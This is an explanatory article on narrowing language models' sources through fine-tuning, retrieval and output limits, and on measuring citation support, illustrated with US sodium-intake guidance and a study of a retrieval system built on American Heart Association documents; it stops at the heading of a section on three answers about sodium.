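# Domain-specific fine-tuning and source restriction of language models for faithful, attributable answers

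## What it means to narrow a model's sources

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers train it on a large and varied body of writing, much of it from the web, and it can then answer questions on almost any subject. That breadth is a drawback for some uses. A hospital, law firm or nutrition service usually wants answers that come from a short list of approved documents, with references that a reader can check.

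Developers may narrow a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. More broadly, they may use source restriction, which is any measure that limits the documents an answer can draw on, whether during training, when the model answers or in the wording of the output. They hope the answers will then keep to the approved sources, cite them correctly and contain fewer hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements presented as fact.

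The official American answer to "How much sodium should I eat?" is less than 2,300 milligrams a day for the general population aged 14 and over, with lower limits for children. This wording comes from the Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030, in the text posted as *Final Dietary Guidelines*, and the American College of Cardiology's *How Do the 2025-2030 Dietary Guidelines For Americans Measure Up For Cardiovascular Health?* (2026) repeats the figure. The American Heart Association's *How much sodium should I eat per day?* sets the same ceiling but adds an ideal of no more than 1,500 milligrams for most adults, with possible exceptions for people who sweat heavily at work or in sport. Both 2,300 and 1,500 are therefore defensible answers, and a reader needs to know which document the number comes from.

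### How a model holds what it learned

A model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called weights or parameters, often billions of them. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction of the next token (a word or part of a word) with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to make the real one more likely. Over billions of tokens, the weights come to reflect grammar, style and many facts. The finished model keeps the weights but not the text. Its parametric memory is what it can recall from the weights with no document in the prompt.

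A language model can memorise only a limited amount of its training text. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that they could memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. For the largest models, that is roughly 675 megabytes, a small fraction of the text such models usually train on, so they lose much of the detail.

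A language model also doesn't retrieve a fact from a single place in its network. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) took prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" and searched for a minimal set of layers (the network's successive processing stages) that still produced "German". They excluded a layer by replacing its internal signals with those from a prompt about someone else. In two open 8-billion-parameter models, retrieving most facts required several layers, often with gaps between them, and most facts had at least one alternative set of layers that gave the same answer.

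None of this includes a record of where a fact came from. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, argue that models cite unreliably because standard pretraining neglects attribution. The 2,300-milligram limit appears on many web pages, and training on each one changes the weights in roughly the same way, without recording which page caused the change. When a user asks for the source, the model generates a reference as it generates everything else, as a likely string of text, and the reference may not exist. Internal citation, in which a model names a training document from memory, requires special training with an identifier attached to each document, as in *Cite Pretrain* (2025).

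Dates get lost in the same way. Nutrition Insight's *AHA call for population wide reduction in salt consumption*, a news item from about 2010, reports that the American Heart Association had just lowered its recommended daily sodium limit to 1,500 milligrams for the general public. The association's current page is less strict. A model trained on both may retain traces of both, with no reliable indication of which is current.

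### Where developers can narrow the sources

The most thorough option is to choose the entire corpus and train from scratch, so that nothing carries over from earlier training. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, did this with TypewriterLM, a model of 7.24 billion parameters trained on 54 billion tokens of text meant to date from 1700 to 1913. Some later text got in because the library's date field for journals and other serials sometimes gave the year the series began, so newer volumes passed the filter. The team traced an answer about the 1964 Civil Rights Act to one of these volumes. Such leaks were rare, occurring for at most 0.6% of the later events tested. The drawback was poor recall of events from before the cutoff, for which the best version gave the right year and some real information only 6.2% of the time.

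Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) report similar trouble in *Introducing talkie*. Their 13-billion-parameter model was meant to know nothing after the end of 1930, but it could still describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal. They concede that using a modern model to grade talkie's answers while teaching it to converse also inevitably shaped its behaviour anachronistically.

Most organisations start from an existing model instead. In continued pretraining, they continue next-word prediction on raw documents from their field, as *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026) did with Italian medical text. *MedLLM* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to build medical models. Its examples include Meditron, which was trained further on 48.1 billion tokens of PubMed articles, abstracts and clinical guidelines. This method restricts only the new training data, so the model still retains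 what it learned before.

The same goes for fine-tuning on question-answer pairs, where developers choose the examples and training adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a variant that uses fewer computing resources. It freezes the original weights and trains two thin matrices for each chosen weight matrix, then adds their product to it. These small additions can still store a fair amount of information. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured 2 to 3.4 bits per trained parameter, compared with 3.95 when they trained every weight of the same small model.

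Narrow training removes less of the old material than it seems to. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model two sets of invented biographies and then trained it on new ones whose answers resembled only one of the sets. Recall of the other set collapsed, partly recovered even though those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined. They argue that early updates move all the stored facts in a common direction, which hides them without erasing them, while lasting damage builds up fact by fact. A nutrition model that has stopped producing an old sodium rule may therefore still contain it.

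Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) can work without changing the model's weights. Software searches a collection for passages that resemble the question, places the best few in the prompt, and instructs the model to answer from them. If the collection is closed (limited to the Heart Association's pages, say), the developer controls exactly which documents the model receives and can replace an outdated page without retraining. But the model's parametric memory stays intact, and the model can still draw on it. Khalifa and colleagues consider it a major limitation of RAG that the model isn't guaranteed to rely on the retrieved text.

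Standard RAG needs an extra mechanism to give explicit references, according to *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025), a survey of 134 papers. *Large language models in clinical nutrition* (Belkhouribchia and Pen, 2025) describes RAG's output more loosely as "citation-backed".

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 178 official guidelines from Brazil's public health system, about 5.4 million tokens in total, or a ten-thousandth of TypewriterLM's corpus. The team had other models rewrite the guidelines as paraphrases, encyclopaedia-style articles and question-answer pairs, then continued the pretraining of a 14-billion-parameter model on the result. When four models did the rewriting, they produced about 70 million tokens. The scores below are percentages of correct answers to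 questions about the 89 guidelines left out of the question-answer training data.

| Version of the model | True/false statements | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 59.4 | 27.9 |
| Fine-tuning on 890 true/false answers | 62.1 | 29.4 |
| Continued pretraining, text from one model | 69.6 | 66.3 |
| Continued pretraining, text from four models | 71.1 | 86.3 |
| Retrieval only, matching by meaning | 87.9 | 86.7 |
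| Continued pretraining (four models) plus retrieval | 71.1 | 94.8 |

The table is a little unfair to fine-tuning, because the 890 answers used for it covered only the other 89 guidelines, while continued pretraining included rewritten text from all 178. But even on the guidelines it covered, fine-tuning raised the open-question score only from 30.8% to 32.8%, so it probably taught the model the form of the test more than the content of the guidelines. Retrieval without any training matched the best continued pretraining on open questions and beat it by 17 points on true/false statements.

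The last row is odd because the further-trained model did no better on true/false statements with the guideline passages in its prompt than without them. A tendency to agree may explain this, since it could well outweigh what the passages contain. Half of the statements were true, and the original model answered "true" 49.9% of the time, but continued pretraining raised this to 58.9%. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for correct and reasoned verdicts, brought the combined system to 94.0%. None of these scores measures citation, and a right answer counts the same whether it came from a passage or from the weights.

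Finally, developers can limit the output text. The strictest form is verbatim quotation, which a program can check against the source. Luo and colleagues applied a looser rule to the examples that taught TypewriterLM to follow instructions. Each answer could contain only words and numbers from its source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. An answer can follow this rule and still be false. For example, the federal sodium text gives 2,300 milligrams for people aged 14 and above and 1,500 for ages 4 to 8. The sentence "Ages 4–8: less than 2,300 mg per day" is wrong, even though it uses nothing from outside that text. A limit on wording also removes nothing from the model's weights, which still influence what it quotes.

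### Correct, supported and faithful

A correct answer matches the facts, but the source it cites supports it only if the answer follows from the source's content. Suppose a model correctly answers a question about sodium with "less than 2,300 milligrams a day" but cites a passage on food labels, which explains only that "low sodium" means 140 milligrams or less per serving. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes that this gap between correctness and support is most acute in long answers, which can't be scored by simply matching them against a reference answer.

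Now suppose the model cites the Heart Association's page, which does contain the limit. The citation supports the claim, but the number may still have come from parametric memory. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) use the term post-rationalization for cases where a model produces an answer from its weights and then attaches a document that agrees. They consider a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and causally affected it. In their example, a model writes "The capital of Germany is Berlin" and cites a document that contains the same sentence, so the output looks identical whether or not the model used the document.

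The difference is where the claim comes from, and it starts to matter when the page and the model's memory differ. If the Heart Association lowered its limit, a system that used the page would give the new number, while a system that answered from memory would still give 2,300 and might cite the new page for it. One way to test this in advance is to change the number in the supplied copy and see whether the answer changes.

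A faithful answer can still be bad if its source is outdated. Heart Highway's *Heart Disease and Stroke Prevention Program*, a page still online in May 2026, advises no more than 1,500 milligrams of sodium for anyone who is over 51, is African American or has high blood pressure. If a closed collection includes that page, a healthy 60-year-old who asks will be told the limit is 1,500, with an accurate citation, although the federal limit at that age is now 2,300. The harm here is small because the American Heart Association considers 1,500 ideal.

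The same page makes a worse mistake when it recommends "1,500 mg (or about 2/3 tsp) of salt", which confuses salt with sodium. Two-thirds of a teaspoon of salt contains about 1,500 milligrams of sodium, but 1,500 milligrams of salt contains only about 600 milligrams of sodium. A system that quotes its sources verbatim would repeat the mistake.

### The four claims

The case for narrowing is that it keeps answers within the chosen sources, improves citation, makes the model easier to interpret, and reduces unsupported claims. A language model can show some of these benefits without the others, because it has parametric memory and composes its own sentences. A search engine that only displayed passages would more or less have all of them or none.

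An answer can draw only on the Heart Association's page and still cite no source or cite the wrong page. An answer that draws only on the Heart Highway page can also be out of date.

A model's citations can improve while the content of its answers still comes from somewhere other than the cited sources. Training on well-placed references may only make the model better at finding a passage to fit a number it would have given anyway, a behavior that Wallat and colleagues found to be common. The usual scores, citation precision (the share of citations that support their claims) and citation recall (the share of claims that their citations fully support), would still go up.

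Interpretability means explaining why a model gave a particular answer, from either its training text or its inner workings. A known corpus makes it easier to trace an answer to the training text. Luo and colleagues could trace a leaked answer to a specific volume because they had assembled the collection themselves, though their model was still wrong or lacked knowledge about most of the history it was asked for. As for the inner workings, Hochman and colleagues found that storage in general-purpose models is scattered. This gives little reason to expect that a narrower corpus would put each fact in one findable place, though they did not test specialised models.

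Whether unsupported claims fall depends partly on whether one counts false statements or statements without a source. After continued pretraining, the Brazilian model answered 86.3% of open questions correctly with no document in its prompt. It made far fewer false statements but still gave clinicians no passage to check. Even a system restricted to the sodium page might add a remark about potassium from memory that is true but outside its sources. A system can also lower the count through abstention, declining to answer when its permitted sources do not settle the question. That would sometimes be the right response to the sodium question, since the "I" in it could be an eight-year-old or a firefighter.

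## How support and citation are measured

The basic way to measure support is to ask a human reader whether the source backs the statement. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) calls a statement "attributable to identified sources" if the system supplies a source with it and an ordinary reader would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s is the statement. For example, "adults should eat less than 2,300 milligrams of sodium a day" passes with the federal guidelines as P but fails with a page about food labels.

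The test only works on statements that make sense on their own, and replies in a conversation often don't. If a user asks about a six-year-old and the system replies "Less than 1,500 milligrams", the rater has to expand this to "A six-year-old should eat less than 1,500 milligrams of sodium a day" before judging it. Rashkin and colleagues therefore split the task in two. Raters first decide whether they understand the reply from the conversation alone, with the source hidden so that they can't use it to fill in gaps. They then read the source and judge whether it supports all of the information in the reply, which fails if even one detail is unsupported.

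Truth plays no part in this. Heart Highway's advice that confuses salt with sodium would pass, as long as the system cited Heart Highway.

The test distinguishes models that have the source from models that don't, as it should. On one set of conversational questions, raters judged 87–88% of the understandable answers attributable when small fine-tuned models were given the source passage, and 22–25% when the models answered without it. The human-written reference answers in some datasets scored surprisingly low, with 54.1% attributable for news summaries and 15.6% for conversations based on Wikipedia. Fine-tuning on examples like these probably teaches a model to add information that its source doesn't contain.

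### How far raters agree

Raters sometimes disagree, so studies report how often they agree. The raw percentage of matching judgements overstates agreement when most answers fall in one category. Suppose two raters each mark 90% of claims as supported, at random. They would be expected to agree on 82% of the claims by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If the raters agreed on 90% of the claims, with each still marking 90% as supported, kappa would be (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Krippendorff's alpha makes a similar correction for any number of raters. On both scales, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

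Rashkin and colleagues had five trained raters judge each answer. Across four datasets, pairs of raters agreed on 88–92% of attribution judgements, with an alpha of 0.69 to 0.79. Two of the paper's authors then acted as experts on 50 examples from each of two datasets, and alpha between raters and experts was lower, at 0.54 and 0.61. The experts were stricter. For example, when an answer named John Adams but the supporting sentence gave only the surname, the raters accepted it and the experts did not. Raters agreed with each other 80% of the time on whether summaries were understandable, but their agreement with the experts was no better than chance.

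Raters can consistently apply a standard that an expert would reject. This matters more for diet and medicine, where a lay rater may not notice that a passage applies only to adults. Rating scales, like those in the American Heart Association study in the next section, have the same problem.

### Precision and recall with an entailment model

Human rating is slow. Even with practice, Rashkin's raters needed over a minute to rate a conversational answer and more than four minutes to rate a summary. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) introduced ALCE, an automated benchmark with 1,000 questions from each of three datasets. ALCE replaces the rater with an entailment model, a language model trained on labelled pairs of texts to predict whether the second text follows from the first. The model, called TRUE, has 11 billion parameters.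 It takes a premise (the cited passages) and a hypothesis (the claim) and outputs 1 if the claim follows and 0 if it doesn't.

Write φ(premise, hypothesis) for that output. Gao and colleagues treat each sentence of an answer as a statement s with a set of citations C, and compute two scores:

- **Citation recall** is 1 for a sentence if C is not empty and φ(all passages in C joined together, s) = 1. Otherwise it is 0. The answer's recall is the average over its sentences.
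- **Citation precision** is 1 for a citation c if its sentence has a recall of 1 and c is not "irrelevant". A citation is irrelevant if φ(c, s) = 0 and φ(the other passages in C, s) = 1, meaning that c doesn't support the sentence alone and the others manage without it. The answer's precision is the average over its citations.

Here is an invented answer about sodium. Passage A gives the federal limit for people aged 14 and over, B gives the Heart Association's maximum and ideal intakes, and C defines "low sodium" on food labels.

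| Claim | Cites | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The federal limit is less than 2,300 mg a day from age 14. | A | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. The Heart Association considers 1,500 mg or less ideal for most adults. | B, C | Yes | 1 of 2 |
| 3. "Low sodium" on a label means 140 mg or less per serving. | C | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 4. Potassium helps offset the effects of sodium. | A | No | 0 of 1 |

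Three of the four claims have full support, so recall is 0.75. Three of the five citations count, so precision is 0.60. Claim 4 is true but not fully supported, because passage A doesn't mention potassium.

Both scores are sensitive to things that a reader would hardly notice:

| Change to the answer | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Claim 1 cites the Dietary Guidelines as a whole, and the scorer requires a passage | 0.50 | 0.40 |
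| Claim 1 becomes two sentences, with the citation after the second | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Claims 3 and 4 share one sentence, followed by both citations | 0.67 | 0.40 |

A strict scorer rejects the vague citation in the second row, so the answer loses one supported claim and one correct citation. A lenient scorer would search the whole document, find the limit and leave the scores at 0.75 and 0.60. Gao and colleagues avoid the question by cutting their sources into 100-word passages. *Cite Pretrain*, whose models cite whole documents by title, splits each document into 512-token chunks, picks the most relevant ones and accepts the citation if any of them entails the claim. Either choice is reasonable, but the resulting scores aren't comparable. Document-level and paragraph-level citations are both common, appearing in 43% and 40% of the papers that Schreieder and colleagues surveyed.

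In the third row, the answer reads "The federal limit is less than 2,300 mg a day. It applies from age 14", with the citation at the end. Most readers would take that citation to cover both sentences. Under ALCE's rule, the first sentence scores 0 because it has no citation of its own.

In the last row, the label definition and its valid citation get no credit because they share a long sentence with an unsupported remark about potassium. *ALiiCE* (2024) describes a related fault in ALCE's rule. If one passage supports a whole sentence and a second supports only half of it, the second counts as irrelevant. ALiiCE instead breaks each sentence into its smallest claims and scores those. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025), a survey, also notes a proposal to replace entailment models with general language models as judges, though it still treats human evaluation as the gold standard.

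Gao and colleagues compared ALCE with human raters on a sample of answers from three systems. ALCE matched the raters' judgement 85.1% of the time on recall and 77.6% on precision (kappas of 0.70 and 0.53). Its main weakness was in handling partial support. When ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, the raters agreed only 66.1% of the time.

Automatic scores also overstate gains when a system optimises for them. In one experiment, ChatGPT wrote four answers to each question and the researchers kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, automatic recall rose by 8.6 points but human-judged recall rose by only 4.6. On ELI5, a set of questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", automatic recall rose by 10.2 points and human-judged recall by 8.9. Fine-tuning a model with such a scorer as the reward carries the same risk, probably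 to a greater degree.

Even a perfect score doesn't establish provenance, which needs a separate test with altered passages.

### Scoring against one correct document

Some studies skip entailment and compare the citation with an answer key, in which the test's designers have marked one "gold" document as the right source for each question. Hits at k is the share of questions for which the gold document is among the model's k highest-ranked candidates. Khalifa and colleagues use k = 1 and k = 10. At k = 1 the measure resembles what a user would experience, because the user sees the model's first choice. At k = 10 it shows whether the model can roughly identify the source, which is useful to a researcher but less so to someone checking a reference.

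Their version restricts the model's output to identifiers of real training documents, so the model cannot invent a source. It also counts only questions that the model answered correctly. A model that answered only a tenth of the questions correctly, but cited well on those, would get a high score, so hits at k should be read alongside answer accuracy.

Scoring citations against an answer key takes little work and needs no judge, but it counts every document outside the key as wrong. If the key lists only the federal text on sodium, a model that cites the American College of Cardiology's page, which repeats the limit, gets 0 even though the page supports the claim. Khalifa and colleagues avoid this problem because each fact in their invented biographies appears in exactly one document, but real collections contain many repeated facts.

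*Cite Pretrain* scores citations in its short-answer tasks against a single gold document, after merging near-duplicates in the collection. The team then used GPT-4.1 to check the citations of their best 7-billion-parameter model on one of these tasks, which uses invented documents. In 7% of the examples, the model cited a document that supported its answer but wasn't the gold one, so the score missed a valid citation. In another 6.2%, it cited the right document but gave a wrong answer, which a citation score alone would count as a success. The undercount of valid citations would likely be worse for dietary guidance, where many organisations publish the same few numbers. A sensible compromise is to run an entailment check or a human check on citations that miss the gold document.

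### Scoring a refusal

ALCE's citation scores penalize abstention. If a system writes "The sources do not settle this" without a citation, that sentence gets a recall of 0. A plain count of unsupported claims has the opposite fault, because a system can get a perfect score by refusing every question.

Gao and colleagues showed how easily a system can get good citation scores without being much use. For each question, they returned the top search result word for word as the answer and cited that same result as the source. Citation precision and recall were both 99.4%. When they returned only the first two sentences of the result, the citation scores were still 98.7%, but the answers contained just 18.9% of the correct short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. They concluded that citation scores need to be used alongside measures of correctness and fluency. The case for this is even stronger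 when a system can decline to answer.

The test set should include both questions that the permitted sources can answer and questions that they can't. Suppose it has 80 answerable questions and 20 unanswerable ones. A system that declines everything makes no unsupported claims and correctly abstains 20 times, but it leaves all 80 answerable questions unanswered. A system that answers everything gives at least 20 unsupported answers. A better system might answer 72 of the 80 and 2 of the 20. Those two numbers, together with accuracy and citation scores on the answered questions, describe the system fairly well. The 2 out-of-scope answers count against it even if they are true, because the reader can't check them against the sources.

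Anyone who wants a single score has to decide how heavily to penalize errors. Suppose a correct and supported answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an unsupported answer loses c points. A system that has probability p of being right gains on average p − c(1 − p) by answering, so it should answer only if p is above c / (1 + c). With c = 3, the threshold is 75%. Many ordinary benchmarks set c = 0, which makes guessing always worthwhile. The right value of c depends on the use, and a clinic would presumably set it higher than a recipe site.

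### Whether a scorer that works in one place works in another

All of this assumes that the automatic scorer agrees with human judgement on the material being scored. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, a June 2026 audit by three researchers at Amazon Web Services, tested that assumption with eight scorers. Five measure how similar two texts are. One measures word overlap, two compare the meanings of sentences, one combines overlap and meaning, and BERTScore compares texts token by token using a language model's internal representations. The other three are models trained to judge whether one text supports another: a general entailment model, an entailment model whose training included fact-checking data, and MiniCheck, which was built for this task.

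The main test used 1,610 human judgements from AttributionBench, which combines four datasets, on whether a cited source supports a sentence from a generated answer. The team also used HAGRID, a separate set of 2,150 judgements about long answers, and VitaminC, with 4,000 judgements on short edited claims. They measured each scorer by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen supported claim above a randomly chosen unsupported one. A perfect scorer gets 1 and random guessing gets 0.50. The table shows six of the eight scorers.

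| Dataset | Word overlap | Similar meaning (MPNet) | BERTScore | General entailment | Fact-check entailment | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
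| HAGRID (long answers) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| VitaminC (edited claims) | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.81 |

The general entailment model was the best scorer on AttributedQA but close to chance on LFQA, where BERTScore was best. The eight scorers ranked in roughly opposite order on the two datasets (Kendall's τ = −0.64, where 1 means identical order and −1 means reversed order). No scorer stayed within the margin of error of the best one on all four AttributionBench datasets, and none worked well on ExpertQA.

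Some patterns held across datasets. The blend of word overlap and meaning ranked at or near the top on all three datasets for a different task, matching an answer to the right passage. Either MiniCheck or the general entailment model came first in each of the three collections in a set of 11,466 dialogue responses. MiniCheck was also the safest single choice on AttributionBench, averaging 0.044 below the best scorer for each dataset.

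It is still unclear why the general entailment model did so poorly on LFQA. Long answers can't be the whole reason, because the model did best on HAGRID, whose answers are also long. Long evidence is a more likely explanation, since LFQA's sources average 321 words, three times as many as AttributedQA's, while HAGRID's are short quotations. But doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference, and its scores on AttributedQA and ExpertQA were 0.93 and 0.60 even though their evidence is similar in length. MiniCheck reached 0.85 on LFQA, so the failure is specific to this model rather than common to all entailment models. The audit did not include TRUE, the model used in ALCE.

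Past performance was a poor guide to the choice of scorer. The team picked the scorer with the best average on three of the four datasets and applied it to the fourth. On average, it scored 0.172 below the best scorer for that dataset, a larger gap than using the general entailment model everywhere would have left. With AttributedQA held out, for example, the team picked BERTScore, which got 0.69 there, while the best scorer got 0.90. In a second collection of eight datasets, four different scorers came first on at least one dataset, and the general entailment model's scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.95. MiniCheck averaged only 0.015 below the best scorer in that collection, so the case for it as a default is a bit stronger than the four main datasets suggest.

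Claude Opus 4.8, a large language model used as a judge, avoided the worst failures and scored between 0.73 and 0.92. It beat the best automatic scorer on two of the four datasets, at about 100 times the cost. It abstained on 15% of the items, returning no usable score, and the headline figures leave those items out. When the team gave every missing item a neutral 0.50, the scores fell by only 0.02 to 0.03, but the missing items may still have been the hard ones.

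Agreement between model judges is weak evidence that their judgments are correct. On 160 items, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (kappa 0.83) but only moderately with the human labels (about 0.47).

Suppose a developer validates the general entailment model on short questions about sodium, each with a short passage, and gets an AUROC of 0.90. The developer then uses the model to evaluate a system that answers from long clinical guidelines. The audit suggests that the AUROC is very weak evidence of the model's accuracy on this new material. If the model performs near chance there, its scores could fail to show a real improvement from fine-tuning, or could track something irrelevant, such as passage length.

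The audit recommends labeling a representative sample from the new domain by hand, comparing several scorers on it, and reporting the chosen scorer with its uncertainty. The sample need not be large. If a scorer agrees with people on about 85% of claims, 200 labels are enough to estimate that rate to within roughly 5 percentage points, and 50 labels to within 10. The developer should also use the new sample to reset the cut-off between "supported" and "unsupported", because AUROC measures only how well a scorer ranks claims, and a scorer can rank them well but still have a badly placed cut-off.

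For dietary answers, the sample should include otherwise correct sentences with a wrong number, such as 1,500 milligrams where the source gives 2,300. VitaminC's edited claims are the closest match in the audit, and resemblance-based scorers reached only 0.60 to 0.63 on them.

The audit's main datasets are all in English, and it compares scorers on individual claims, so it doesn't show that choosing a bad scorer would reverse the ranking of two complete systems. Scorer errors may matter less when averaged over many answers, but a developer can't assume so, particularly when the two systems differ in how long their answers are or how much text they cite.

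## A model that answers from American Heart Association guidance

In *Evaluating Large Language Models and Retrieval-Augmented Generation Enhancement*, Parameswaran, Bernard and colleagues (2025) tested source restriction by connecting Llama 3-70B, an open model from Meta, to a small collection of American Heart Association documents and asking it 30 ordinary questions about diet and heart disease. They put the same questions to Llama 3-70B without the collection, to OpenAI's GPT-4o, and to Perplexity, a commercial service that searches the web before answering.

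The comparison between the two versions of Llama is the most useful because they have the same weights. Comparing with Perplexity is informative too, because it also retrieves documents but isn't limited to an approved list.

### How the system worked

The collection, which the team called a knowledge bank, had 15,074 words. It contained pages from the healthy-eating section of the association's website and its scientific statement on diet, *2021 Dietary Guidance to Improve Cardiovascular Health* (Lichtenstein, Appel and colleagues, 2021). The team kept it small partly to avoid the contradictions that a larger collection might contain.

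They cut the documents into passages at headings and subheadings. An embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers (a vector) representing its meaning, processed every passage and each incoming question. The software then ranked the passages by cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The numerator multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and the denominator removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. The five highest-scoring passages went into the prompt even if none of them answered the question, so the language model had to recognize when they were irrelevant.

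The prompt instructed the model to use the passages to "inform" its answer and to list its sources in a section called "Citations". If the model couldn't work out the answer from the passages, it had to refer the user to a dietitian or medical practitioner. The prompt also included a sample answer in the right format. It didn't explicitly limit the model to the passages, so the model could still add information from its parametric memory.

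The team set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks each token, to 0.5. Software divides the model's raw scores for candidate tokens by this number before converting them to probabilities. A token that is three times as likely as another at a temperature of 1 becomes nine times as likely at 0.5. In early trials, answers at temperatures below 0.4 kept strictly to the guideline wording but explained little, while those above 0.6 included speculative dietary advice. The team therefore accepted answers somewhat less close to the source in exchange for a more conversational tone. The team illustrated the effect of temperature with sample answers from GPT-4o, which are weak evidence about the best setting for Llama.

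A Stanford dietitian specialising in preventive cardiology helped develop the questions, which covered topics such as cooking oils, sodium, eggs, red meat, alcohol and popular diets. Parameswaran and colleagues asked each system every question three times, which gave 90 answers per system. The paper's first three authors, two dietitians and a physician, then marked the answers against the association's guidelines.

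### What the reviewers found

The reviewers scored appropriateness (including accuracy, relevance and clarity), reliability (consistency across attempts) and potential harm as 0 or 1, and guideline adherence from 0 to 2. A standard formula estimated the US school grade needed to read each answer, with about grade 8 as the target for public health material.

| Measure | Llama 3 with retrieval | Plain Llama 3 | GPT-4o | Perplexity |
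|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriateness (0–1) | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Inappropriate, out of 30 questions | 1 | 12 | 5 | 10 |
| Partially appropriate, out of 30 questions | 10 | 6 | 17 | 11 |
| Reliability (0–1) | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.37 |
| Guideline adherence (0–2) | 2.00 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.91 |
| Harm (0–1, lower is better) | 0 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Reading grade (lower is easier) | 11.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

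Retrieval improved appropriateness, and the difference was statistically significant against all three other systems. "Partially appropriate" means that at least one reviewer objected to at least one of the three answers. If we count these questions with the inappropriate ones, retrieval reduced the number with any bad answer from at least 18 to 11. That is a large improvement, but 11 is still more than a third of the questions. Most of the remaining faults were a lack of clarity. For example, when asked about red meat, the model recommended whole, unprocessed foods, which the reviewers considered irrelevant.

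Perplexity did no better than plain Llama on appropriateness, even though it could search the web. This suggests that the choice of documents mattered more than having documents at all, although Perplexity may have used a different underlying model.

The gain in reliability is much less certain. The retrieval model scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, but its differences from Perplexity (P = .75) and plain Llama (P = .16) were not significant. Its score of 0.47 is also low for a system that should find the same five passages each time it gets the same question. The variation presumably came from random token sampling, so a lower temperature would probably have reduced it.

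The team also counted questions on which a reviewer accepted the first answer but rejected a later one. This happened on three questions for plain Llama, five for GPT-4o, four for Perplexity and none for the retrieval model. The team compared this to drift, a change in a model's performance over time, and suggested model updates as a possible cause. Chance is a simpler explanation. If each answer independently had a 50% chance of being appropriate, the pattern would appear on 37.5% of questions, and the highest rate here was GPT-4o's 17%.

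#### Harm

Reviewers marked an answer as harmful if it was wrong, misleading or incomplete in a way that could damage someone's health. On average, they marked about 16 of the 30 answers from plain Llama as harmful, 8 from GPT-4o, 7 from Perplexity and none from the retrieval model. The difference between the two versions of Llama was statistically significant, but the retrieval model's differences from GPT-4o (P = .06) and Perplexity (P = .12) were not. The study therefore gives good evidence that retrieval made Llama safer by the reviewers' standard, and weaker evidence that it made Llama safer than the commercial systems.

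The analysis may have been too cautious because it treated the scores as independent, even though every system answered the same questions. A paired comparison might well have found more differences. But finding no harmful results on 30 questions is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The published confidence interval for the one significant difference, 0.128 to 0.648, looks like a copying mistake, because it is identical to the interval for reliability against GPT-4o and isn't centred on the difference of 0.53. Judging by the width of the other harm intervals, the correct one is about 0.26 to 0.80, which still excludes zero.

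Many of the harmful answers were too specific. One recommended 1,600 to 1,700 calories a day for everybody, and another recommended three meals and two snacks. Lichtenstein and colleagues clearly support the objection to the calorie figure, noting that energy needs vary widely with age, activity, sex and size. Other ratings are more debatable. The reviewers decided that a recommendation to get 55–60% of calories from carbohydrate contradicted the benchmark of 45–60%, although the recommended range lies entirely within the benchmark. They were worried about patients who need to stay between 45% and 55%, which is a reasonable concern about a narrow recommendation but does not show that it is dangerous.

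#### Reading level

The retrieval model's answers were about two school grades harder to read than the others, a significant difference in every comparison. On carbohydrate types, its answers scored 10.7, compared with 6.1 for plain Llama. They quoted the guidelines and used long, formal sentences, while the other systems used more headings, bullet points and short descriptions. A model restricted to documents written for clinicians will tend to pick up their style, which is a problem if the readers are patients.

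### Three answers about sodium

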